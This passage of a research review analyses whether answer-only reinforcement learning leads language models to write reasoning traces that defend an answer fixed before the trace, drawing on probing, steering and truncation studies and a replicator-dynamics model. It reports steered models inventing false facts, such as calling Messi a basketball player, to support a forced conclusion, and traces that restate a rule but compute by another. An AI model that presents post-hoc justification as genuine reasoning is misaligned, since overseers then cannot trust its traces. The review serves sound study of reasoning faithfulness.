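| Task | Probe AUC before the trace | Accuracy gain from a trace (points) | Answers changed when dots replace the trace | Answers changed by a misleading trace |
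|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | 0.993 to 0.998 | −1.4 to +2.6 | 0 to 2% | 10 to 38% |
| Anachronisms | 0.988 to 1.000 | −10.4 to +11.8 | 2 to 14% | 52 to 78% |
| Sports Understanding | 0.808 to 0.961 | +7.4 to +11.2 | 10 to 52% | 16 to 54% |
| Logical Deduction | 0.688 to 0.878 | −0.2 to +24.2 | 0 to 20% | 18 to 40% |

On Social Chemistry, all the measures suggest that the answer is settled before the trace is written. The probes are nearly perfect, traces lowered accuracy slightly in four of the five models, and removing the trace changed at most one answer in 50. On Logical Deduction, the probes are weakest and traces raised accuracy the most, by about ten points on average. Accuracy rose from 65.4% to 89.6% for Gemma 2 9B, the largest model.

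Elsewhere the measures conflict. The probe for Qwen 2.5 7B on Anachronisms is perfect to three decimals, yet the model scored almost 12 points higher with a trace than without one. Different prompts may explain this, because the no-trace prompt calls for only the answer and its worked examples omit the reasoning. The measures also conflict for Qwen 2.5 3B on Logical Deduction. Traces raised its accuracy by about 11 points, but the model kept all 50 of its sampled answers when dots replaced the trace. That prompt still included worked examples with reasoning, and the sample contained only correct answers.

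The answer a model leans toward before it writes a trace depends partly on how a researcher elicits it. *Think Before You Lie* (2026), a study of dilemmas about honesty, reports that putting a model into its deliberating mode often flipped its answer toward honesty before it had generated any tokens.

The misleading traces show that a leaning a probe can detect before the trace may still change. On Anachronisms, where the probes are nearly perfect, a few edited words reversed more than half of the answers in every model. Cox and colleagues conclude that the models form such answers before the trace but hold them "defeasibly". On Social Chemistry, answers changed less often, in 10 to 38% of cases. Contrary text could therefore change the verdict, but the models' own traces almost never did, which makes them justifying traces.

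### Pushing the model toward an answer

A probe might pick up something that merely accompanies the answer. To test whether the probe's direction affects the answer, Cox and colleagues steered the model by adding multiples of that direction to its activations at every token after the prompt. For comparison, they steered equally strongly in random directions at right angles to it. Steering along the probe's direction flipped more answers, and the difference was largest in the bigger models, which random steering hardly affected.

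The traces that came with flipped answers often contained invented facts. One model had correctly answered a sports question about the footballer Lionel Messi. Steered toward "yes", it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and so reached the wrong conclusion. Another had judged "telling on people" inappropriate. After steering, it described the behavior as commendable whistleblowing and approved of it. In other cases the stated facts were true, but the conclusion did not follow from them. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then rejected the statement that they were.

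These inventions are the closest experimental match to post-hoc justification, because the researchers fixed the conclusion and the model produced reasons for it. However, they were not the most common result. In a sample of 200 steered traces, GPT-5-mini found 47 with a false premise that led logically to the answer, 40 with true premises that did not support it, and 108 with both a false premise and faulty logic. Steering therefore often just made the reasoning incoherent.

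The result is uncertain for two more reasons. The steering also acted on the tokens of the final answer, so it may have changed the answer directly. The direction may also represent a general concept such as "impossible" or "acceptable" instead of a verdict. In that case, steering would change how the model describes the conduct, and the verdict would follow from the description. The lime example is evidence against this second possibility, because the answer changed there without any support from the text.

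In the same experiments on GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model, the probes were much weaker on every task except Anachronisms, and steering worked no better than random steering. Cox and colleagues suggest that models trained by reinforcement learning work out the answer mostly within the trace. If that holds generally, premise 3 is weakest for the models the selection argument is about.

### Reasoning models on easy and hard questions

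Larger reasoning models do settle some answers early. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS 120B on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU-Redux, which mostly requires recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions. Linear probes on single tokens performed near chance throughout the traces, but a probe that pools activations across many tokens worked well. The weak results for GPT-OSS 20B may therefore be partly due to the type of probe, although the probe used on that model read a fixed token before the trace.

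Boppana and colleagues compared the probe with forced answers and with a monitor, a second language model that read the trace so far and named an answer only if the text indicated one. On MMLU-Redux, the probe could predict the final answer from the start, long before the monitor could. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference between the rates at which the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose along the trace was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. On the hard questions, then, the answer became detectable in the text about as fast as in the internal state. The benchmarks differed less for GPT-OSS 120B, with 0.435 on MMLU-Redux and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond.

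Among DeepSeek-R1 and the smaller models distilled from it, the probe predicted the final answer early in the trace more accurately for larger models. For the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, its accuracy started near chance. Larger models can answer more questions in one step, so premise 3 should apply to more questions as models grow.

In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made three Qwen3 models give an answer after every sentence of their reasoning traces. Qwen3-4B changed its answer at some point in only 32% of queries, averaged over mathematics, multiple-choice questions, search queries and choosing a software tool. On about half of the multiple-choice questions, it kept the answer it gave before any reasoning throughout the trace, and it almost never changed its choice of tool. After its last change of answer, it wrote another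 760 tokens on average.

These figures exclude brief reversals, in which the answer changed and then changed back within a few sentences. Such reversals were common, at about three per trace on multiple-choice and numerical questions. Datta and colleagues treat them as noise, but in some of them the model may have considered an alternative and rejected it. An answer that never changed in one run might also have changed in another.

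### What a probe may be reading

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, question whether a successful probe shows that an answer has settled. Before a model writes a candidate's name, its activations must contain the information needed to produce it. A probe applied within a trace may therefore detect the next name the model will write instead of its final answer.

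They tested this on puzzles with several candidate answers, probing Qwen3.5-4B at the token just before it first named a wrong candidate. A probe for the next name was right 96.6% of the time, against 23.4% by chance. A probe for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, against 18.6% by chance. The final answer became readable only just before the model wrote it in the conclusion. Accuracy was 18% sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared there and 86% one token before.

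The result does not hold in every setting. On MMLU questions, with a different probe and Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode, the final answer was much easier to read than the next name. The problem is also less serious for the probes that Cox and colleagues placed before the trace, because the next words there usually begin an argument. It matters most for claims about when the model settled on an answer during a long trace.

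### The commitment boundary

Truncating traces tests more directly whether the answer is settled before the trace is written. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut the traces of three reasoning models after every sentence, on competition mathematics, logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond. They define the commitment boundary as the sentence that raises the model's confidence in its answer the most. For gpt-oss-20b on 500 mathematics problems, that rise was typically 4.6 times the next largest, so the model usually settled on its answer in one jump.

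The boundary's position depended mainly on the model. It came after 13 to 23% of the trace's tokens in a Gemma 4 model and after 43 to 68% in gpt-oss-20b. Before the boundary, the models often had high confidence in a different answer and then switched, so this part of the trace did change the answer. Traces with such a discarded guess were more than twice as long as those without one, and separate traces on the same problem tended to pass through the same guesses.

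After the boundary, the traces still contained hedging and rechecking, but the answer hardly changed. Scalena and colleagues tested this by altering numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on harder mathematics problems. The final answer stayed the same in 95% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, and in 61% when they changed 20% of those before it. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference because, in the "before" test, the researchers discarded the rest of the trace, so no later sentence could correct the errors. In the "after" test, the sound reasoning before the boundary remained in place.

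Because this tail doesn't affect the chance of reward, answer-only training should not systematically remove or lengthen it, unless the training also penalizes length.

The study provides little evidence on how often premise 3 holds, because it excluded questions the model already answered correctly without a trace, along with traces that raised its confidence in the right answer by less than 0.5. Those cases, which Datta and colleagues kept, are the most likely to have an answer settled before the trace is written. The commitment boundary shows instead that a model can start without a firm answer, work towards one, and spend the rest of the trace on text that no longer affects its answer.

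### Questions with no early answer

For ordinary arithmetic, the answer is rarely available at the start of the trace. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, had two Qwen 2.5 models solve 200 grade-school word problems and forced an answer after each step. The 3-billion-parameter model was right 1.5% of the time with no steps, 2% after one, 14% after two, 27% after three and 56% with the full trace. Among the problems each model eventually solved, the right answer was available after the first step for only 3.5% with the 3-billion-parameter model and 4.1% with the 7-billion-parameter model, or about four problems each.

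This is consistent with the multiple-choice results. A model can rank four options by what it already associates with the question, but it can't rank every number that might solve a word problem. On word problems, the trace changes a wrong first guess to the right answer far more often than the reverse.

Garcia also shows that tests that corrupt a trace can mislead. When the 3-billion-parameter model was given a finished trace with correct steps and a wrong last line, it gave the wrong answer 63% of the time. The 7-billion-parameter model did so every time, but the rate was only 1% at 32 billion parameters. In small models, then, corrupting the end of a trace may reduce accuracy simply because the answer appears there. Deleting the closing answer line reduced the effect of corrupting the final third from 76 points of accuracy to 4.

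The chain-following task in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* is the extreme case. The prompt lists the links of two separate chains in arbitrary order and names a starting point on one of them. The model then moves from point to point until it reaches the end of either chain. It earns a reward of 1 if that is the end of the chain it started on and 0 otherwise.

The first theorem is that a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, can't solve this task in a single step if it has a fixed number of layers. For some chain length and some mix of starting points, its expected reward stays a fixed distance below 1. The proof assumes a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory. A model that writes intermediate points can solve the task by following the links, but one that mostly steps backward and wanders until it happens to reach the right end can also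 score close to 1, because the reward doesn't require a direct route.

The second theorem shows that answer-only training still teaches the model the direct route. Let n be the chain length and c the share of training examples that start within a fixed distance of the end. After training time of order n²/(cε²), each step moves forward along the chain with probability at least 1 − ε, even from starting points absent from the training data. The theorem covers a single-layer linear transformer that is already slightly more likely to step forward than backward. It also requires the remaining examples to be hard, with none of intermediate difficulty, though the experiments suggest this restriction is unnecessary.

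A third theorem covers training sets without easy cases. If every example starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain's length from the end, training barely changes the model's behavior, even after a time that grows exponentially with n.

The reason lies in how a wandering model earns its reward. Let h be the probability that the model makes a long jump at some point, after which it is equally likely to finish at either end. Let S₀ be its chance of success if it never jumps. Its overall chance of success is then:

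S = (1 − h) × S₀ + h/2

Suppose each step has a 10% risk of a jump and otherwise moves forward, so that S₀ = 1. Three steps from the end, h is 0.271 and S is 0.865. Cutting the risk to 9% raises S to 0.877, which gives training a clear signal. A hundred steps from the end, S is 0.500 at either risk, so the reward carries almost no information about which steps were good. The model can learn the steps on easy examples and then combine them on hard ones.

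The same pattern appeared when the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on systems of equations, rewarding the answer and its format. Training only on level 15, the highest difficulty, gave 52.9% accuracy on that level. Training on a mix of levels 1 to 15 gave 96.2%, and a mix of levels 1 to 10 still gave 91.6%.

The theorem refutes any claim that answer-only rewards must produce empty traces. But it relies on a task where a first guess is no better than a coin toss, so a trace defending the guess would fail half the time. The task also consists of following links, a computation with no competing considerations to weigh. In the sister's case, which allows a one-word answer, the reward does not force the model to reason. The third theorem shows that where training offers no cases easy enough to learn from, the model's traces keep their initial patterns, even without a KL penalty.

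### Moral and safety questions

Social Chemistry items are a few words long, and the models that answered them are small. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave 100 longer moral scenarios to five recent commercial and open models, first with reasoning off or minimal, then with light reasoning. The majority verdict over three samples changed in 1% of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5.

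The models also named the ethical framework behind each verdict, and that label changed more often than the verdict did, in 9 to 19% of scenarios. This would fit reasoning that mainly found new grounds for an old verdict, but the labels also varied more than the verdicts when the same model answered again in the same mode, so the difference may be noise. Some of the verdict changes may be noise as well. Claude's figure is also weak evidence because Claude used an average of only 33 reasoning tokens per scenario, compared with 2,639 for Qwen3.5.

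Without reasoning, every model gave the same verdict on 79 of the 100 scenarios. On the other 21, reasoning brought the models somewhat closer together. The average number of agreeing pairs rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10, though Madur notes that the result doesn't survive a correction for the number of tests. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) find in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* that verdicts on everyday disputes are least stable when the case is contested.

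Decisions to comply with or refuse a request show a similar pattern. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports that the decision was the same with and without a trace for 70 to 97% of prompts. Where traces did change the decision, they tended to make a model more compliant or more cautious overall, rather than improving its judgment in both directions.

A strong enough argument can still change a model's moral choice. *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning, gave models traces written by human experts. Traces that argued against a model's own choice of action changed that choice in 80.7 to 92.3% of cases, compared with 1.3 to 9.3% for traces that agreed with it. Misleading traces on Social Chemistry had a much smaller effect, at 10 to 38%. The MoReBench scenarios are harder, and an expert's full argument is stronger than a few edited words. If the traces also named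 the favored action, models' tendency to follow the last stated answer could explain part of the effect.

### Which questions meet the premise

Premise 3 holds for questions that a model can answer in one step, such as recall, a choice among a few tools, and short judgments about acceptable conduct. It fails for multi-step arithmetic and for puzzles that require following many links. For graduate-level science, whether it holds depends on the model. It holds for most moral scenarios, and the contested ones are the most likely exceptions. The sister's case has a one-word answer and familiar arguments on both sides, so a large model probably favors one answer from the start, though perhaps not strongly.

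The more strongly a model leans toward one answer, the less the reward can change its traces. If a model ends in "tell" 99% of the time whatever it writes, 92% of its groups of eight responses are unanimous and so leave its traces unchanged. At 95%, two thirds are unanimous, and at 75%, a tenth are. The reward can therefore reshape traces mainly on questions where the model usually, but not always, gives the answer it leans toward.

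## When defending the first answer earns more reward than weighing

Premise 4 is that justifying traces earn the reward at least as often as weighing traces do. Whether this holds for a batch of questions depends on three numbers, and a simplified model with only two kinds of trace shows how they combine.

### The break-even point

Let q be the share of questions on which the model's leaning matches the answer the trainers reward. On a single question, such as the one about the sister, the leaning either matches or doesn't, so q describes many questions together.

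A justifying trace never changes the answer. It earns the reward whenever the leaning is right, so its average reward is q. A weighing trace keeps a right leaning with probability 1 − a, where a is the overturn rate, and replaces a wrong one with the rewarded answer with probability b, the correction rate. Its average reward is:

q(1 − a) + (1 − q)b

Subtracting this from q gives the reward gap between the two kinds:

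Δ = qa − (1 − q)b

Suppose a model's first answer is right with probability q, and weighing the alternatives changes a right first answer to a wrong one with probability a and corrects a wrong one with probability b. Traces that defend the first answer then earn more reward on average only if qa > (1 − q)b, meaning that weighing makes more right answers wrong than it corrects.

Suppose a model's first answer is right on a fraction q = 0.95 of a batch of easy questions. Weighing turns a right first answer wrong with probability a = 0.03 and a wrong one right with probability b = 0.40. Over 10,000 questions, weighing makes 285 of the 9,500 right answers wrong and corrects 200 of the 500 wrong ones. It earns an average reward of 0.9415, which is 0.0085 less than the 0.95 earned by justifying the first answer. On a batch of hard questions with q = 0.60, a = 0.05 and b = 0.50, weighing makes 300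 right answers wrong and corrects 2,000 wrong ones. It earns 0.77 on average, which is 0.17 more than the 0.60 earned by justifying.

Justifying and weighing earn the same reward when q, the chance that the leaning is right, equals b/(a + b). That is 93.0% for the easy batch and 90.9% for the hard batch. Even fairly mediocre weighing therefore earns more than justification unless the leaning is right more than nine times in ten.

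The same condition implies that weighing earns more reward when b/a exceeds q/(1 − q). Here b/a is how many times as often the model abandons a wrong leaning as a right one, and q/(1 − q) is the odds that the leaning was right. In the easy batch, only 200 of the 485 changes of answer that affect the reward are improvements. A model that changed its answer only when the change was more likely to help than to hurt would never lose reward by weighing. So for justification to earn strictly more, the model must abandon correct answers too easily, or weighing must lower reward in some other way. The first is plausible, since expert arguments usually overturned models' own moral choices in MoReBench, though a model's own objections may be weaker than arguments from outside.

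GRPO shifts the break-even point slightly towards justification, because it heavily penalizes the only wrong answer in a group, and on easy questions that answer tends to come from a weighing trace. For groups of eight traces, on average half weighing and half justifying, the break-even q for the easy batch falls from 93.0% to about 91.6%.

### How fast the share changes

Let p = e^θ/(1 + e^θ) be the share of justifying traces, where θ is an adjustable number. This is the softmax function, which language models use to turn scores into probabilities. The expected reward is p times the average reward for justifying traces plus (1 − p) times the average reward for weighing traces. Its slope with respect to θ is p(1 − p)Δ, where Δ is the first average minus the second.

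Under plain gradient ascent, θ changes at the rate of that slope. Since p itself changes at p(1 − p) times the rate of θ, the share follows:

dp/dt = p²(1 − p)² Δ

The natural gradient corrects for the fact that the same change in θ alters the probabilities a lot when p is near one half and very little when p is near 0 or 1. It divides the slope by p(1 − p), which leaves:

dp/dt = p(1 − p) Δ

Biologists call this the replicator equation and use it to describe how a fitter type spreads through a population. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) derives the equivalence for softmax policies. The simplified update applied earlier to the group of eight traces is the step-by-step version of this equation.

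Under the replicator equation, the log odds of the favored kind, ln(p/(1 − p)), grow by Δ per unit of time. Moving that kind from 50% to 90% multiplies its odds by nine, so it takes ln 9/Δ, or about 2.197/Δ. That is about 258 time units for the easy batch, where the gap is 0.0085, and about 13 for the hard batch, where the gap is 0.17 and weighing is favored. At a step size of 0.1, these times equal nearly 2,600 updates and about 130. A training run of a few hundred updates would therefore mostly teach the model to weigh on the hard questions and would barely change its habits on the easy ones.

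Plain gradient ascent is slower, at about 1,560 and 78 units, and a rare starting point slows it much more. Under the replicator equation, raising the kind of reasoning that earns more reward from 1% to 50% takes roughly twice as long as raising it from 50% to 90%. Under plain gradient ascent, it takes about eight times as long. So a model that almost never weighs may fail to learn to do so within a realistic training run, even where weighing earns far more reward.

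With no gap in reward, both equations give a rate of zero, and the share drifts only through random sampling. This holds only if there are just two kinds of trace. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) prove in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* that when a worse kind is also present, plain gradient ascent raises the more common of two equally good kinds faster than the less common one. Suppose a model writes 60% justifying traces, 30% weighing traces and 10% careless ones, and only the careless ones earn less. By the time careless traces have fallen to 1%, justifying traces outnumber weighing traces by four to one, up from two to one. The natural gradient would keep the ratio at two to one.

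Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, analyze a harder version, in which the best kind of reasoning is rare and the second best is common. For example, suppose a model writes 5% weighing traces earning 0.9, 70% justifying traces earning 0.8 and 25% careless ones earning 0.3. Under plain gradient ascent, the share of weighing traces falls at first, although they earn the most, because most of the early gains go to the common justifying traces. They prove that the best kind eventually wins, but their upper bound on the time this takes grows faster than exponentially as that kind becomes rarer relative to the rest.

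Real optimizers don't follow either equation exactly, and a language model's choice between kinds of trace is spread over many tokens. The equations reliably predict the direction of change and the effect of the gap's size, but they are much less reliable for predicting how many updates a particular run needs.

### Rough values from real models

Nobody has published values of q, a and b for moral questions under answer-only training, but some studies report the two averages that determine the gap. In the probing study by Cox and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B scored 89.8% on Social Chemistry without a trace and 88.6% with one. On Logical Deduction, it scored 65.4% without a trace and 89.6% with one.

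We can use the score without a trace as a proxy for what justifying traces earn, and the score with a trace as a proxy for what weighing traces earn. By this measure, justifying traces earn 0.012 more than weighing traces on Social Chemistry and 0.242 less on Logical Deduction. The comparison assumes that a model told to answer at once leans the same way as it does before writing a trace, that trainers would reward answers that match the benchmark's labels, and that every trace the model writes is a weighing trace.

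The last assumption almost certainly fails on Social Chemistry, where deleting the trace hardly ever changed the answer. If all the traces there were justifying ones, the difference would not measure the effect of weighing. The difference could also be chance, since 1.2 points is only six questions out of 500 and the average gap across all five models is 0.2 points. On Logical Deduction the difference is 121 questions out of 500. If some of those traces were justifying ones, the true advantage of weighing was larger.

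A second kind of estimate compares answers within one trace. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, collected 3,427 responses from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They used a language model to find each possible answer stated in a trace, and called the text between one answer and the next a reflection. Over 90% of reflections confirmed the previous answer, and usually less than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one.

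These figures support premise 4 less strongly than they seem to, because a reflection that confirms a right answer loses no reward, and the few that correct a wrong one add some. For all eight models, the final answer was right more often than the first on average, by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points, so corrections outweighed overturns. The comparison gives only the net difference, so many pairs of a and b would fit it. It also treats the first stated answer as the leaning, although Qwen3-8B, for example, wrote an average of 7,918 tokens before stating one.

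Some results differ from the averages. On the AMC, an American school mathematics contest, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B was right 92.8% of the time with its first answer and 90.7% with its last. With q that high, overturning a few correct first answers is enough to make weighing earn less than defending, as in the easy batch. However, the difference is only about seven responses out of 332 and may be due to chance.

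Problems where a model's first guess is no better than chance lie at the other extreme. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, trained small transformers to say whether a string of bits has an even or odd number of ones. A quarter of the training examples worked through the bits one at a time, and the rest gave only the answer. After this training, the models' short responses were right half the time and their long ones almost always, but their most likely response was still a short guess. A brief period of GRPO that rewarded the final answer then raised accuracy from chance to 100%, and responses to 50-bit strings lengthened from one token to 50.

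If trainers keep only the right responses and train on those, the share x of long responses becomes 2x/(1 + x), so the odds of a long response double every round. A model that starts with 5% long responses reaches about 46% in four rounds. Tsilivis and colleagues found the same lengthening when they gave a 3-billion-parameter Llama model grade-school problems, only 5% of them with worked reasoning, and then applied GRPO.

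| Setting | Defending earns | Weighing earns | Gap Δ | Time units for the better kind to go from 50% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy batch (invented) | 0.950 | 0.9415 | +0.0085 | 258 |
| Hard batch (invented) | 0.600 | 0.770 | −0.170 | 13 |
| Social Chemistry, Gemma 2 9B | 0.898 | 0.886 | +0.012 | 183 |
| Logical Deduction, Gemma 2 9B | 0.654 | 0.896 | −0.242 | 9 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B, first and final answer | 0.812 | 0.847 | −0.035 | 63 |
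| Mathematics, DeepSeek-R1-0528, first and final answer | 0.891 | 0.906 | −0.015 | 146 |
| Parity of 50 bits | 0.500 | 1.000 | −0.500 | 4 |

Training can also move a batch of questions across the break-even point. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. First-answer accuracy rose by 7.7 points in the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.6 points in the 32-billion-parameter one, while the extra gain from reflection rose by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. So q increased, but the models got little better at repairing mistakes. With a = 0.05 and b = 0.50, weighing earns 0.17 more reward than justification at q = 0.60, 0.06 more at 0.80 and only 0.005 more at 0.90. At 0.95, justification earns 0.0225 more. A model might therefore learn to weigh on some type of question, come to know the usual answer, and then gradually stop weighing.

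### Charging for length

Weighing usually takes more words than justifying, because the trace has to develop a case for the other side. An answer-only reward ignores this. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) points out that it pays the same for a right answer after 50 tokens as for one after 2,000. Once trainers charge for tokens, the condition for justification to win becomes:

qa − (1 − q)b + (extra cost of the weighing trace) > 0

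*Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Zhou and Hu, 2026) starts from a method that subtracts a length penalty from the reward for a right answer. The penalty is 0.1 times the response's length, divided by the width to which the program pads responses. The method applies this penalty to only part of the response. If it covered the whole response, and justifying traces had 200 tokens, weighing traces 600, and the padded width were 2,000, a right answer would earn 0.99 after a justifying trace and 0.97 after a weighing trace.

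With the penalty, the average rewards on the easy batch become 0.9405 for justification and 0.9133 for weighing. The gap in favor of justification grows from 0.0085 to 0.027, and the time for justification to go from 50% to 90% falls from 258 units to 81. On the hard batch, weighing still earns more, by 0.153 instead of 0.17. The penalty matters most for batches between these two in difficulty. With the easy batch's values of a and b, the break-even q drops from 93.0% to 88.8%, so on a batch where the leaning is right 90% of the time, the penalty alone is enough to make justification earn more than weighing.

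The accuracy figures from Kang and colleagues make the calculation more realistic. DeepSeek-R1-0528 wrote about 3,100 more tokens after its first answer and gained 1.5 points of accuracy. At that rate, with a width of 16,384 tokens, it would earn 0.852 by stopping at the first answer and 0.849 by continuing. Qwen3-8B gained 3.5 points from about 3,300 extra tokens, so it would still earn more by continuing, at 0.789 against 0.773.

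Penalizing long responses is now common, but the methods differ. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek's report on its latest Flash model, describes a capped penalty per token that is stronger when the user asks for less reasoning effort. *FrogNano* (2026), on a coding agent with 4 billion parameters, exempts a set number of tokens and then reduces the reward for successful attempts with the logarithm of the length. If a trace that defends the first answer and one that weighs alternatives both fit within the exemption, this penalty does not distinguish between them. *DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cuts responses off at a maximum length, and reports that its recipe shortened output by more than 70% while beating the accuracy of earlier methods.

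A length penalty does not reward justification as such, since it also lowers the reward when a model settles on "tell" and then defends the verdict for another 500 words. On questions with a reliable leaning, a very short trace or none earns the most reward. The penalty reliably discourages considering "do not tell" when doing so seldom changes the verdict.

### Selection by success

The two-type model predicts that answer-only training increases the use of whichever way of reasoning earns more reward, even if the language model initially favors neither. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, tested this while controlling which ways of reasoning the model had learned. They gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct arithmetic problems in a system of eleven numbers, each represented by an arbitrary symbol. In evaluation problems, the model had to apply a series of operations to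 a given number. In inversion problems, it was given the result and had to recover the starting number.

The researchers taught the model a forward method, which works through the operations in order, and a backward method, which undoes them from last to first. Either can solve both types of problem, but the forward method suits evaluation and the backward method suits inversion, because the other method leaves an equation to solve. One version of the model learned only the forward method, another learned only the backward method, and a third saw each problem solved by one of the two at random. All three reached about 80% accuracy on problems with two to five steps. The mixed version did no better than the others because it picked the less suitable method about half the time.

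They then trained each version with GRPO on problems with six to nine steps, scoring only the final answer. The mixed version rose from 47.0% to 95.7% on these harder problems. Within about 40 training steps, it had learned to use forward reasoning on evaluation problems and backward reasoning on inversion problems. The forward-only version stayed at 58%. The backward-only version reached 51%, mastering inversion but gaining nothing on evaluation.

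When evaluation problems made up 75% or 90% of the training set, the share of forward traces rose to about the same percentage, and accuracy stayed near perfect. The model was matching its method to the problem. If training had simply amplified the more common method, backward reasoning would have disappeared. A reader who saw only the responses might have mistaken the rise in forward traces for a growing preference for the forward style.

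The experiment is good evidence that a reward for the answer can select among whole ways of reasoning according to how well they work. But the two methods differed hugely in success. On the harder evaluation problems, the forward-only version began at 97% and the backward-only version at 12%. There is no reason to expect a gap of 0.0085 to sort methods as cleanly. The two methods were also equally common at the start, and neither was a justifying trace, since each computes an answer from the given numbers. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that in earlier work, reinforcement learning settled on a single output format that was not always the best one available.

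Chen, Li and Zou found similar selection among methods that no one had deliberately taught the models. They sorted responses to number puzzles, long sums and hard mathematics problems into recurring patterns, such as checking after every step or only at the end. After training, the models used the patterns with higher success rates more often, while the success rate of each pattern sometimes hardly changed.

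If a model can match ways of reasoning to types of question, the selection argument applies to each type separately. The model might learn to weigh the options where its first answer is often wrong and to defend that answer where it nearly always earns the reward. If the model can't tell the types apart, training favors whichever way of reasoning earns more reward on average across all questions. With the invented numbers, the advantage of weighing on hard questions is twenty times the advantage of justification on easy ones, so justification earns more overall only if more than about 95% of the questions are easy.

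A habit learned on one set of questions can carry over to another. Barzdukas and colleagues trained a small Gemma model to answer as one of two characters, Alice or Bob. Alice answered questions labeled A and refused those labeled B, and Bob did the reverse. After reinforcement learning on the A questions alone, the model always answered as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on the A questions and fell from 40% to zero on the B questions, which were identical apart from the label. The same thing happened when the characters differed in the language of their reasoning, English or Chinese, instead of their names. The researchers created the link between character and refusal on purpose, so the experiment does not show how often such links arise naturally.

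For the question about the sister, the gap on mathematics or coding could therefore matter more than the gap on moral questions if a model's training contains few moral questions. Most measured gaps on mathematics favor weighing, so a reasoning style carried over from mathematics would more likely help than hurt.

### The argument that shortcuts are simpler

Chen, Zhang and colleagues reach a more pessimistic conclusion in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (ACL 2026). They divide what a model can learn from a question into a causal feature, C, which is the logic needed to derive the answer, and a shortcut feature, S, which happens to correlate with the right answer in the training data. According to their main theorem, training on outcomes allows a solution that relies on S and carries almost no further information about C. The model's leaning toward its first answer loosely corresponds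 to S, and weighing the alternatives to C.

The theorem rests on two assumptions. The first is that once S is known, C gives no further information about the reward. In the two-type model, this means that weighing adds nothing on the training questions, so the theorem assumes premise 4 instead of deriving it. The assumption is false in a batch like the hard one, where weighing corrects half of the wrong leanings, so the theorem does not apply there.

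The second assumption is that shortcuts are much easier to learn than reasoning. This breaks the tie, since a model that earns the same reward either way would end up with whichever is easier. Chen, Zhang and colleagues define ease by how many examples a model needs when it starts from random parameters. But reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained model that can already write both kinds of trace, so the relevant measure is how often it writes each. In their experiment, they treat the shortcut as needing almost no further training because pretraining has already taught it, which is a more sensible measure than the one in their definition.

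A step is also missing between the assumptions and the conclusion that training favors shortcuts. The theorem establishes that a shortcut solution exists, but the claim that training finds it relies on a general tendency of gradient descent towards simple solutions, which the proof assumes without deriving. The paper calls its formula for this tendency a "conceptual surrogate" for the real training objective.

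One experiment used 472 mathematics problems in two versions, one with ordinary rules and one with a changed rule, such as doing addition before multiplication. Under that changed rule, 2 + 3 × 4 equals 20, not 14. Qwen2.5-7B trained on answers alone got 79.2% of the ordinary problems right and 43.6% of the changed ones. When training scored each step instead, the model got 81.1% and 73.4%. The model trained on answers alone often restated the new rule in its trace but then calculated by the old one.

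That is a good example of reasoning that cannot change the answer, and scoring steps has a large advantage in all three models tested. But the results do not include the models' scores before training, so we cannot tell whether answer-only training strengthened a habit left by pretraining or merely failed to remove it. Only the first would support the claim that the reward favors shortcuts.

A second theorem, that more training data of the same kind cannot fix the problem, fits the two-type model better. Adding questions on which the first leaning is already right gives weighing nothing to correct. The added questions need to include some on which the leaning is wrong, though judging by the invented numbers, a small minority can be enough.

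### Traces that defend and check

A model can argue for a view and check it in the same trace, so dividing traces into two kinds may look artificial. Chen, Zhou and Hu provide some evidence that the functions of reasoning overlap. They trained a classifier to label passages of mathematical reasoning as setting up the problem, calculating or revising the approach, and allowed a passage to have several labels because one passage often serves more than one of these functions.

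The definitions used here depend on whether the trace can change the answer, and that comes in degrees. Let s run from 0, for a trace that never puts the leaning at risk, to 1, for a full weighing trace. If a trace in between spoils right leanings at the rate sa and repairs wrong ones at the rate sb, its average reward is q − sΔ. Under the replicator equation, the average of s across the model's traces then changes at this rate:

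d(average s)/dt = −Δ × (variance of s)

The sign still depends only on the gap, so the model's traces become more open to revision when weighing earns more reward than defending the first answer, and less open when it earns less. The variance of s replaces p(1 − p), which is the variance when s can only be 0 or 1. If the model's traces are all equally open, the variance is zero and the average doesn't change.

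The harder part of the objection is that a trace might check selectively. A model could argue for "tell", then check one key fact, such as whether the patient has agreed to tell her sister herself, and change its verdict only if she has. This check would have a low overturn rate (a) and a high correction rate (b). With q = 0.95, a = 0.005 and b = 0.40, it would earn 0.965, more than either kind of trace earns in the easy batch.

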